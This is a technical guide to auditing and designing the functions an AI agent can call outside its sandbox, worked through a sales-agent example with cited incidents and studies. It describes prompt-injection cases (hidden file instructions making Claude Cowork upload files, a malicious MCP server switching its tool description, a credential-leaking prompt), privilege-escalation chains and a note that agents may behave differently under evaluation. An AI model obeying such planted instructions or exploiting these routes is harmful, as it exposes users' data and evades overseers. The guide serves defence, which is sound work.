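A tool's schema rarely includes its location or credentials, so someone has to read the code and the deployment settings. The inventory entry for credentials should describe everything the account can do, even if the tool uses only a little of it. In an example from the NSA, users gave GitHub's MCP server blanket access to act for them. Its tools could then read private repositories and write to public ones, which is enough to publish a secret. An entry that recorded only "works with the user's repositories" would not have shown this risk.

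Optional arguments belong in the inventory too. In another of the NSA's examples, an attacker uses the `context` argument of a mathematics tool to trigger file operations, while the mathematical input and output look normal.

It also helps to note when the program checks permissions. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a support agent that checks them only at startup. An attacker who takes over one of its components can keep using the startup approval to make account changes that should each require a new check.

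These entries show accounts with too much power and security settings exposed as function arguments, such as OpenClaude's switch for turning off the sandbox. They don't show whether the checks in the code work.

### 3. State the worst effect of each function outside the sandbox

For each function that acts outside the sandbox, assume that an attacker chose every argument the model fills in, and write down the worst result in one sentence. The inventory then looks like this:

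| Tool | Where it runs | Credentials | Arguments the model fills | Worst effect outside the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `run_python` | Container | None | Code | None directly |
| `read_mail` | Server | Shared sales mailbox | Search words | Gives the model any message in the mailbox |
| `import_file` | Server | `reports` account | Path on the server | Copies any file the account can read into the container |
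| `export_file` | Server | `reports` account | File name, destination path | Overwrites any file the account can write |
| `query_sales` | Server | Database account that can read every customer | Customer number | Shows any customer's prices to any user of the agent |
| `send_mail` | Server | Shared sales mailbox | Recipient, text, attachment | Sends anything the model has to anyone |
| `start_helper` | Server | `reports` account | Task, whether to use the container | Runs code on the server without the container |
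| `restore_backup` | Server | Administrator | Backup name | Replaces current files with old ones |

`run_python` is the only tool that stays inside the sandbox, although it looks the most dangerous. The column for worst effects shows that `export_file` can overwrite the agent program's own settings, which its harmless-looking schema description, "save a finished report", doesn't mention.

Writing down the worst effects a function can have reveals paths, recipients and customer numbers that nobody has restricted. The method depends on how well the auditor understands the code. An auditor could easily believe that a path check works when a race condition like OpenClaw's defeats it. Automated analysers can trace arguments through a large program, but someone still has to decide which effects matter.

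### 4. Find the other routes to the same functions

A function may have callers other than the model. These are usually web endpoints, local services, sub-agents and plugins, and a restriction on the model's route to the function may not apply to them.

Microsoft's guide includes a search for agent processes that are waiting for connections on an open port. The NSA recommends scanning the network regularly for MCP servers that need no login, have known flaws or were never approved. Because these servers can change ports, it suggests comparing each scan with the last.

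On the example's server, the scan finds a web endpoint that a colleague built for a nightly job. The endpoint can run any of the eight tools by name, under the administrator's account, for anyone who has the password. That password is in a settings file that the `reports` account can read.

A port scan would miss Docker's socket, which looks like a file, so the team also has to check which sockets the sandbox's settings leave open.

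Sub-agents need their own entries. Three of the four kinds of attacker in *Delegation Without Trust* have no counterpart in a check on a single agent's calls: those who steal or reuse a token, those who gain privileges as work passes between agents, and those who control a sub-agent. For `start_helper`, the team should therefore record which tools, credentials and sandbox the helper receives. Here the helper gets all eight tools, and the model decides whether the helper gets the container.

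This search catches a policy missing on one route, as on OpenClaw's tool endpoint, but it can't find a route where nobody sends a request.

### 5. List what the agent can write and which programs read it

Cohen and colleagues divide a sandbox boundary into three layers: what the agent can run, what files it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files. The tool inventory covers little of the third layer. A team can fill in the rest by turning on file auditing for every folder the agent can write to, using the system normally for a week, and checking which programs open the files.

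An audit should list saved instructions and tool outputs as well as files. Microsoft's guide advises reviewing an agent's saved instructions for new rules and newly trusted sources, because a change there can steer the agent in later sessions. The NSA warns that another agent may treat a tool's output as instructions.

| What the example agent can write | What reads it | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
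| Files in the working folder | Publishing program, every hour | It publishes finished reports, and also obeys a settings file that can name a command |
| Notes for later sessions | The same agent | It may follow them as instructions |
| Other files on the server, through `export_file` | The agent program, at startup | It loads its own settings |
| Mail from the sales mailbox | Customers, staff and the accounts department's agent | The accounts agent may follow a request to pay an invoice |

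The publishing program is an indirect bridge, like the editor extensions in Cursor. It would stay open even if the team removed every tool except `run_python`.

A week of auditing misses programs that read the files only rarely, such as when someone opens a new project, and programs that someone installs later. Reading the settings of the programs that do appear helps a little, since a publishing program's manual would probably mention the settings file.

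### 6. Check combinations of tools

The example now has ten routes out of the sandbox or into the model's knowledge: eight tools, the web endpoint and the publishing program. There are 10,000 possible sequences of four routes, and with 100 routes there would be 100 million, which is too many to check by hand.

It is quicker to use the calculation of reachable authority, with one list for what the model can learn and one for what it can change, and to repeat it until a complete pass adds nothing. In the example:

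1. On the first pass, `read_mail`, `query_sales` and `import_file` let the model learn the mailbox's contents, every customer's prices and every file that `reports` can read. Those files include the endpoint's password. `start_helper` lets it run code outside the container, where there is network access.
2. On the second pass, the password and the network access together open the web endpoint. The endpoint runs `export_file` as administrator, so the model can change any file on the server.
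3. On the third pass, `import_file` through the endpoint adds every file that only the administrator could read.
4. The fourth pass adds nothing.

No single row of the inventory shows that the model can overwrite any file on the server. Each pass takes ten checks, one for each route, and every pass except the last adds at least one entry. If the finished lists have 20 entries, the work takes at most 21 passes, or 210 checks. With 100 routes and the same number of entries, it would take at most 2,100 checks. That is tedious but possible, and a simple script could do most of it.

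The lists record facts one at a time, so they would miss two changes that are harmless separately but cause a leak together, as in the repository example from Siu and colleagues. They would catch such a pair only if someone had already listed it as a danger. Broad entries such as "can read server files" also hide differences that may matter.

ASD's ACSC and its partners consider it insufficient to analyze an agent's components separately. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that starts with the losses an organization wants to avoid and works back to the actions that could cause them. For the sales agent, one such loss is a competitor seeing a customer's prices. The agent could cause this through `send_mail`, or through the publishing program if its website is public. A team can use both approaches, working backwards to find combinations of harmless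 facts that the lists miss and using the lists to find losses that nobody thought of.

### 7. Decide whether to remove, narrow, gate or keep each function

Removing a function makes it unavailable to the model, narrowing it limits what any call can do, and gating it adds a check on each call by software or a person. Removal is worth considering first because a removed function needs no check.

| Function | Decision | Change |
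| --- | --- | --- |
| `run_python` | Keep | None |
| `read_mail` | Narrow | Only the folder for report requests |
| `import_file` | Narrow | Only a folder of source data |
| `export_file` | Narrow | One fixed folder that no program runs files from |
| `query_sales` | Gate | Check that the logged-in user handles this customer |
| `send_mail` | Gate | A person approves mail to outside addresses |
| `start_helper` | Narrow | Helpers always use the container and get no extra tools |
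| `restore_backup` | Remove | Staff run it themselves |
| Web endpoint | Narrow | Only the tool the nightly job needs, without administrator rights |
| Publishing program | Narrow | Ignore settings files in the working folder |

The team should then check the combinations again with the new limits in place. In the example, the team finds that the sales agent could send a payment request to the accounts department's agent without anyone's approval, because that agent has an internal address. It then changes the rule so that a person approves all mail except replies to the user who made the request.

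ASD's ACSC and its partners advise that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A prompt instruction to seek approval leaves the decision to the model, but the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* says that approval can be enforced with controls in the system, "not just prompt-layer instructions".

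Making the team justify each function catches unneeded access that has built up over time. It won't catch a badly chosen rule, such as one that lets an approval screen show a message's recipient but not its attachment.

### 8. Test with a scripted stand-in for the model

The result of a test with a real model depends on both whether the model makes a forbidden call and whether anything stops that call. If the model refuses to make the call, the test doesn't show whether anything would have stopped it. This happened when Bugcrowd first tried to reproduce the Codex flaw. ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

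Mellafe Zuvic avoided this problem by replacing the model's output with a fixed one that always requested the same change of payout account. The toolkit's code was real, but the merchant's system behind it was a mock that recorded any change that got through. The 48 prepared variants altered details such as the letter case, the type of a value or the name of the tool, and some inserted invisible or lookalike characters. In a separate control test, all ten legitimate calls went through. This control was needed because a check that refused every call would also block the forbidden ones.

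A team can do the same with its own agent:

1. Make a copy of the system with test accounts, a test mailbox and marker files in places that the agent must not touch.
2. Replace the model with a script that returns prepared tool calls in the model's usual format. Leave the agent program, its checks and its tools as they are.
3. For every rule from the previous step, send at least one call that should succeed and several that should fail.
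4. Judge each result by its effects. A call that returns an error message may still have changed a marker file.
5. Repeat the calls through every other route, including the web endpoint and a helper agent.
6. Run a second script inside the sandbox that tries to reach the host functions directly, because attacks like the one on Vercel's relay need no request from the model.

For `export_file`, the script might save a report to the permitted folder, then try to save one to a folder outside it, to a folder whose name begins the same way, and through a link that leads out of the permitted folder. For `query_sales`, it could request a customer's data, withdraw the user's access to that customer and repeat the request. If the second request succeeds, the program is relying on an old approval.

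The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore recommends "deliberate negative tests" of safety controls before deployment. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Agency published advisory on cybersecurity risks of OpenClaw* (2026) dates that advice to 28 May.

Scripted tests are good at catching checks that don't work, checks missing on one route, and checks that let a call through when they crash. They give the same result each time, except where timing matters. For a race condition like Snyk's, a test would need 17 independent attempts to bring the chance of missing it below 1 percent.

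The tests cover only the forbidden calls that someone thought to write. Mellafe Zuvic notes that the zero failures in 48 variants apply only to those variants, and leaves timing attacks and longer adaptive attacks for later work. The tests also don't show how often a real model would make the forbidden calls, so a team that wants to know has to test the model separately.

### 9. Compare every release and log calls across the boundary

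An audit describes only one version of the agent. The simplest way to keep it current is to save the recorded schemas with the source code and block any release that changes them until someone approves the difference. The comparison should include descriptions, optional arguments, default settings, credentials and the versions of any MCP servers. If the sales agent's next release adds an `overwrite` argument to `export_file`, a script finds the new argument and a person decides whether it needs a rule.

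This catches a stray label in the code or a new setting that an old denylist doesn't cover. It misses a change in a tool's behaviour if the schema stays the same. The NSA reports that a trusted MCP server can often gain new abilities or access to more data without new approval. If the team can obtain the server's code, it can pin the version and also compare the code. Otherwise, it can only repeat the scripted tests and look for different effects.

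Comparing permission rules is harder than comparing schemas, because a small edit can allow many more calls. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Progent, a system that uses a solver (a program that reasons about logical conditions) to detect when new rules would expand an agent's privileges. A person must then approve the expansion. Progent lets a language model draft the rules, whereas Mellafe Zuvic would allow no model output into a policy, even before deployment. Progent's approval step reduces the risk from model-drafted rules, but how much depends on how well the person reviews each proposed expansion. For a policy as short as the sales agent's, writing the rules by hand is little extra work.

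Logs let auditors check what an agent did between releases. The NSA recommends recording every tool call with its exact arguments, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result (a short fingerprint that reveals later changes). The identities should include the person who made the request as well as the agent. Otherwise, when someone misuses an agent, the log lists actions that the agent's account was allowed to take, without showing who requested them.

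The agent must not be able to edit the log. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete one. In the example, `export_file` could originally have overwritten any log owned by the `reports` account. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that an agent's actions can now be recorded in stores the agent can't alter.

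The logs also have to cover the whole period of exposure. For a code-injection flaw in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft advised teams to investigate the whole time between installing a vulnerable version and upgrading. If a tool was exposed by mistake, saved tool lists would show when, but they are of little use if the logs are kept for only 30 days. Logged arguments can include customers' private data, so keeping exact copies longer also increases the privacy risk.

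A log of tool calls would miss the publishing program, which acts without a tool call. To catch it, the host has to record which programs start other programs and which files they read.

### Tools that load later and services whose code stays hidden

Some agents discover tools while they run, so no list made beforehand can be complete. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious MCP server, connected to the same client as a trusted one for WhatsApp, got the client to expose the user's messages. An audit at installation would have passed the malicious server, because it gave a harmless tool description at first and switched to a harmful one after its second use.

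The NSA advises caution with run-time discovery unless something verifies where a tool came from or authorizes its use. A stricter policy is to refuse every tool that isn't in the audited inventory, as the first stage of Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate does. To stop a switch like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration, the program would also have to compare the tool's full schema with the audited one each time, since the name could stay the same. The user loses much of the convenience of run-time discovery, but an agent with access to private messages can probably do without it.

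The team can't read a remote service's code, but it can work out an upper limit on the damage by assuming that the service will do anything the credential permits. For the sales agent's mail service, that means reading and sending everything in the shared mailbox. If that is unacceptable, the team needs a weaker credential. The limit doesn't cover what the service does with data it has already received, so the NSA recommends running MCP servers locally when they process private data.

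### Questions for vendors

A company that buys a coding agent usually can't inspect all of its code either. Cohen and colleagues suggest seven questions to put to the vendor:

- What can the agent write?
- Which programs on the host trust those files?
- Which local services can the agent reach?
- Which commands run without approval, and for what reason?
- Does the policy look at command names, at paths, or at what a command really does?
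- Can the product tell the user's files from the agent's?
- What does the product record when a trusted program runs something the agent wrote?

The questions focus on indirect bridges and local services, where Pillar found most of its escapes. The last two also describe what Pillar's own product does, so a vendor that answers them poorly may still have a sound sandbox. A buyer should also request the full tool schemas and the accounts each tool uses, which the seven questions leave out. It also helps to ask which controls are deterministic and which depend on how the model behaves, a question from Pillar's threat-modelling list.

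A buyer can check some of the answers. If the vendor says that nothing outside the sandbox runs the agent's files, the buyer can have the agent create a harmless program that records what started it, as Lisichkin did with Cursor. The buyer can then use the editor normally for a few days. If the record shows that a process outside the sandbox started the program, the vendor is wrong. An empty record would be weaker evidence, since whatever runs such files may not have run this one yet.

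## Design rules for functions that cross the boundary

The audit of the sales agent found ten routes to check, and the team had to change nine. The developers could have avoided most of that work by writing the functions for a caller that might be hostile. Eight rules help developers do this. Each takes some choice away from the model or the code it writes, which makes the agent a little less flexible.

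### Offer functions only by deliberate choice

The agent program should keep a written list of functions and offer the model only those. Developer helpers such as `restore_backup` belong in a separate module that the program doesn't load when it builds the list.

```
Before: tools = every labelled function in sales_functions
After:  tools = [run_python, read_mail, query_sales, export_report]
```

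In the second version, a stray label like the one in Semantic Kernel has no effect, and a reviewer sees each new tool as a change to one line. The drawback is some duplication. If developers need to copy files anywhere but the model only needs to copy them to one folder, the developers have to write two functions.

A short list of functions can still grant a lot of authority. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* describes an MCP server that reaches the company's entire API, from domain names to file storage, through two tools called `search` and `execute`. A reviewer would learn almost nothing from those names. The limits have to come from the credential and the code behind `execute`, so the list should also include the worst effect each function can have.

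### Let trusted code fix destinations, identities and security settings

```
Before: export_file(file_name, destination_path, use_sandbox)
After:  export_report(file_name)
```

In the second version, the host program takes the destination from its own configuration and the user's identity from the login session, and the model can't change any security setting. If the user must choose, for example between several hotels, Baig and colleagues suggest a tool that lists the permitted choices and a server that checks the selection against that list.

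Some argument values change with every task. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of `send_money(recipient, amount)`, where allowing the tool would let the model pay anyone. It fixes the exact recipient for one use. A separate model call, which receives only the user's request and the tool schemas, plans the task before the agent reads any outside content.

This fails if the user says "pay the invoice in my inbox", because the recipient's account appears only in the untrusted email. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses a looser rule that accepts any recipient found in trusted material, but it would refuse this payment too. The tool could instead pay only suppliers already in the company's records, but somebody would have to keep those records up to date.

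A function that crosses the boundary should restrict which account a request uses, as well as where the request goes. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, needs Anthropic's API to work, so its network allowlist included that API. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an outside report in which a file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the API was on the allowlist. Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session token issued to the agent's virtual machine.

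### Pass a handle instead of a free path

```
Before: import_file("/any/path/on/the/server")
After:  import_file("source-3")
```

The second version borrows from object-capability systems, which use the kind of unforgeable ticket that Hardy recommended for the compiler. A reference to an object is also the permission to use it. A program can get a reference only by starting with it, creating the object, or receiving the reference from a program that already has it. Habitat Chronicles (2017) quotes Hardy's summary of the idea: "don't separate designation from authority".

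A model produces only text, so it can't hold an unforgeable object. The host can hold the objects for it:

1. At the start of a run, the host opens the files the task needs and gives each a label.
2. It keeps a table for that run, in which "source-3" might stand for one open, read-only file.
3. The model sends a label, and the host looks it up.
4. If the label isn't in the table, the host refuses the call.

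The labels don't have to be secret if each run has its own table, because a model that guesses another label in the table reaches only a file that the run may already use. Because the host has already opened the file, nobody can redirect the call by swapping a symbolic link. The host can withdraw access by deleting the entry. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) lists the belief that capabilities can't be revoked as one of three common misconceptions.

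An agent that has to search for a document needs a handle to a whole folder, because the host can't prepare a handle for a file that nobody has identified yet. A folder handle is convenient but grants more access than a handle to one file. In Claude Cowork, for example, the user picks a folder, and Anthropic offers three levels of access: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. File names inside a folder still need checking, including for symbolic links. A handle also can't prevent misuse of what it covers, as Leong's deletions inside the permitted folder showed.

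### Sandboxes that expose only chosen functions

If the model writes code instead of individual tool calls, the code can hold real object references. Varda and Pai, in *Code Mode*, described such a system for Cloudflare in September 2025:

1. The agent program turns the tools of its connected MCP servers into ordinary programming functions.
2. The model gets a single tool, which runs code, and writes a short program that calls those functions.
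3. The program runs in an isolate, a lightweight compartment of the JavaScript engine used in Chrome, with no internet access.
4. Each function call goes to a supervisor outside the sandbox, which adds the access key and forwards the request.
5. The model receives whatever the program prints.

The functions reach the sandbox as "bindings", which are live objects rather than addresses and passwords. Varda (2025), in *Sandboxing in Cloudflare Workers*, calls this a capability-based permissions model. A newer account from March 2026, by Varda, Pai and Gupta, in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, uses a chat room as its example:

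```
Before: network access, an API key and post(room_id, text)
After:  CHAT_ROOM.post(text)
```

The developer passes in an object for one room. The code can read that room's history and post to it, but the object has no function for choosing another room.

Varda and colleagues prefer wrappers to filters on web requests, because a filter has to account for every header and parameter that might change a request's meaning. With a wrapper, the developer writes only the permitted functions. The Claude Cowork leak supports their view, since the filter in that case checked where the request was going but not whose key it carried.

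Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, recommends a similar design, mainly to save money. In its example, loading only the tool definitions a task needs cuts the text the model processes from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. The design also helps privacy, because a program can move a document from one service to another without showing it to the model, and text the model never reads can't steer it. Anthropic also suggests that the client program could enforce fixed rules about where data may go.

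Converting tools into functions doesn't limit what they can do. The sample functions in Varda and Pai's article come from a documentation server, and one of them fetches any web address. Code in that sandbox has no internet connection of its own, but it can call this function to have the server fetch a page, and it can send data out by including it in the address. A developer therefore has to choose the functions as carefully as tools that the model calls directly. The supervisor also has to check every call, because a program can make hundreds of them before the model or a person sees any output.

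The isolation may be weaker than a virtual machine's. Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in this JavaScript engine than in typical hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines. Cloudflare adds a second sandbox layer and installs security patches within hours. Anthropic points out that running model-written code requires isolation, resource limits and monitoring that direct tool calls don't need.

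### Do the work inside the sandbox where possible

```
Before: make_chart(data_path, output_path), run on the server
After:  run_python(code), run in the container, then export_report(file_name)
```

A mistake in a chart program can then damage only the container's files, and only one narrow function crosses the boundary. Snyk's fix for OpenClaw moved file operations into the container for the same reason. Cloudflare offers a library with a virtual file system that lets an agent search and edit entries in a database and cloud storage as if they were files.

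Anthropic's Claude Cowork shows the limits of this rule. Its first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine. No program outside the machine could grant an exception, but the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent program out and kept code execution inside, and it says this change had little effect on security.

Anthropic also moved the MCP servers that run on the user's computer out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there and broke when the virtual machine was updated, and some had to talk to local programs such as databases. This is a bigger concession, because each of those servers can now act on the host. Anthropic lets administrators decide which ones to allow. The virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from companies' security software. As a workaround, Anthropic lets administrators collect the logs afterwards.

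### Prefer allowlists that fail closed

```
Before: if recipient in blocked_recipients: refuse
After:  if recipient not in allowed_recipients: refuse
```

The second check refuses a new or misspelled recipient by default. It should also refuse when the list is missing or the check crashes. A common mistake is to skip the check when the list is empty, which allows everyone instead of no one. Baig and colleagues avoid this in their hotel system by adding an always-false condition to the database query when a user has no hotels, so the query returns nothing.

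Failing closed also blocks legitimate work. Baig and colleagues' system at first refused a user's whole login if one group membership looked wrong, which locked out a real user after an administrator clicked in the wrong place. The system now ignores and records that mistake but still refuses malformed permissions.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two standard sets of agent tasks. With its checks on and no attack under way, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. That drop reflects all of AgentCap's checks, not only its allowlists. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, report a loss of at most three points for a system that checks each call just before it runs. The size of the loss therefore seems to depend heavily on how well the rules fit the task.

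People also widen allowlists to avoid interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Five percent allowed every command. Another 43 percent allowed a language interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because Python can run any other program. An allowlist entry should name an operation, such as "run the project's tests", rather than a program or an internet domain. After the Claude Cowork leak, Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain grants access to every function available there.

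### Put one checkpoint on every route

```
Before: chat -> check A -> tool;  web endpoint -> check B -> tool
After:  chat or web endpoint -> authorize(caller, tool, arguments) -> tool
```

AgentCap splits the checkpoint into two parts. A policy engine decides on each request and issues a signed token for one action on one resource. A gateway in front of the tools verifies the token. In the banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. If one agent passes work to another, the second agent's token can't allow more calls or last longer than the first agent's. Each of these operations took less than 0.2 milliseconds in the tests, so leaving them out would save little time.

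A single checkpoint is also a single point of failure, and developers usually have to write it themselves. Anthropic found that the established isolation software in its products worked, but the allowlist proxy it had written itself failed. The checkpoint should therefore be small and backed by a second limit, such as an operating-system account that can write to only one folder.

For databases, the second limit can be the database's own access rules. In Baig and colleagues' tests, these rules were safer and faster than the application's checkpoint. For a user with 20 hotels, queries through the checkpoint took about 6.5 times as long, mainly because the database lacked a suitable index. Setting up the rules requires permission to change the production database, which many teams building agents won't have.

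### Identify callers by a secret issued for the run

```
Before: accept if the request comes from localhost
After:  accept if the request carries this run's token, then check the arguments
```

AutoGen Studio and Vercel's relay showed that a network address or a command line proves little about a caller. A random token is much harder to fake, but it proves only that the caller had access to it. A token like TanStack's identifies the agent only if nothing else in the sandbox can read it, which is doubtful once the agent has installed a software package that runs under the same account.

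Baig and colleagues saw a version of this problem by accident. Their test program kept every trial's session file in one folder, and some agents used a file belonging to another trial. The log attributed what they did with it to the trial that owned it, so one Claude agent appeared to have obeyed a planted instruction when it hadn't. The researchers found these cases by comparing times. Each run should therefore have its own sandbox, with no access to other runs' secrets.

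Even then, it is safest to assume that all the code in the sandbox can read the secret, and to limit what the secret can be used for. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that does this for Git. The sandbox holds a limited credential, and the proxy attaches the real GitHub token only after checking both the credential and the request, including whether the push is to the permitted branch. Code that stole the limited credential could still push bad changes to that branch. A one-time authorization for each call, like Vercel's, prevents that, but it means that scripts in the sandbox can't call the function by themselves.

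### Treat files leaving the sandbox as untrusted

```
Before: publish(folder), with settings read from the folder
After:  publish(folder, settings), with settings from the server's configuration
```

The publishing program in the sales example should treat everything in the folder as content, not as instructions. Anthropic made a similar change to Claude Code after three reports between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the clearest case, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and a hook in those settings ran immediately. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading the settings. This protects users who decline, but someone who accepts without looking will still run the hook.

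Text needs the same caution, including the notes an agent saves for later sessions. Anthropic also warns against trusting a helper agent's summary more than the web page it summarizes.

Developers can fairly object, because they often want an agent to change build scripts and settings. The host can allow these changes by showing each one and applying it only after someone accepts it, or by running the changed script in another sandbox. Either way, the developer waits longer to see whether the change works.

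### Why fixed rules miss harmful combinations

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) studies a problem that none of these rules fully solves. A developer asks an agent to copy a configuration file into a new project, then to publish the project on GitHub. If the file contains a secret key, the two steps together leak it. Claude 4.5 Haiku leaked the key this way in the paper's test. A fixed rule that blocks publishing would do so even when the file is harmless, and users would soon turn the rule off.

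Their proposal sets new limits for every call:

1. An analyser reads the tool's code and lists its effects, such as writing files or using the network.
2. The tool's developer wraps each of those operations in a small sandbox that receives its limits along with the call.
3. The analyser confirms that no operation avoids its sandbox and that the tool can't alter the limits.
4. Before each call, the agent program chooses limits to suit the task and the data involved. It refuses the call if the tool has an unprotected effect that would break them.

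In the GitHub example, the limits could hide the configuration file while the rest of the project is published, or turn off the network for that call.

Adam and colleagues replayed three recorded sessions, each in a harmless and a harmful version:

| Protection | Harmless sessions allowed | Harmful sessions stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
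| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Analysis with limits for each call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Three sessions illustrate the idea but are too few to estimate how often it works. The prototype also assumes that something else supplies the right limits for each call. In the GitHub session, the researchers made sure the agent knew whether the file held a key. The test therefore shows that a program can enforce good limits, but not how it would find them. The analyser handles only tools written in Rust, and Adam and colleagues expect more false refusals in Python and JavaScript. Using a tool on someone else's server would also require proof that it runs the analysed code.

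AgentCap handles combinations more simply. The operator lists pairs of powers that one session may never hold together, such as reading customer records and sending outside email. A program can check these rules before the agent is deployed. In a test policy with eight powers, the program checked all 28 pairs and found that conflicting rules had made it impossible to delete a customer. Fixed pairs are easier to review than limits that change with each call, but they also block harmless cases, which is the problem Adam and colleagues describe. That may be acceptable for an agent with a narrow job, like the sales agent.

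### What human approval adds

A person may know things that no rule contains, such as whether a customer really asked for a price list. Approval is therefore useful where the permitted values can't be listed in advance. The prompt has to show what will happen, and the answer should cover only that call:

```
Before: Allow send_mail?  [Once] [Always]
After:  Send prices.xlsx to anna@example.com?  [Send this message] [Cancel]
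```

The host should build the prompt from the call's real arguments, because a steered model could write a misleading summary.

Approval works badly when people have to give it all day. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. Better evidence comes from a controlled test in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

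Anthropic ran this study to support a product that replaces most prompts with an automatic classifier. The testers also had less to lose than real users, because they weren't working on their own projects. The true rate may well be higher, but it would have to be several times higher to rely on approval as the main defence.

The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. Adding the testers' decisions would have caught only six more, raising the total to 89.6 percent. A classifier is a model making a judgement, and this one missed some dangerous commands, so it can't replace fixed limits on what a function can do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

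Users may pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of individual requests, although many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with security. A sandbox helps by making most permission prompts unnecessary. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code, the number of prompts fell by 84 percent.

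Some attacks get past even an attentive user. In an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like ordinary teamwork. One step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt, and in 25 repeats Claude sent the credentials 24 times. A user who believes in the task will probably approve its steps. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have helped.

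### How much usefulness to give up

Strict isolation limits what an agent can do. Anthropic's chat product, claude.ai, runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files. This protects the user's computer well, but the agent can't tidy a folder or fix a project on it. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine and makes its developers more productive.

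Strict limits also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. Users who lose patience can turn the protection off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks. A moderately strict rule that people leave on may therefore protect them better than a very strict one they turn off.

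This is a good reason to narrow bridges instead of removing them. The sales agent can do its whole job with an `export_report` function that writes to one folder. If the finance team later wants its reports somewhere else, a developer can add a second labelled folder in a few minutes without giving the model access to the rest of the disk.
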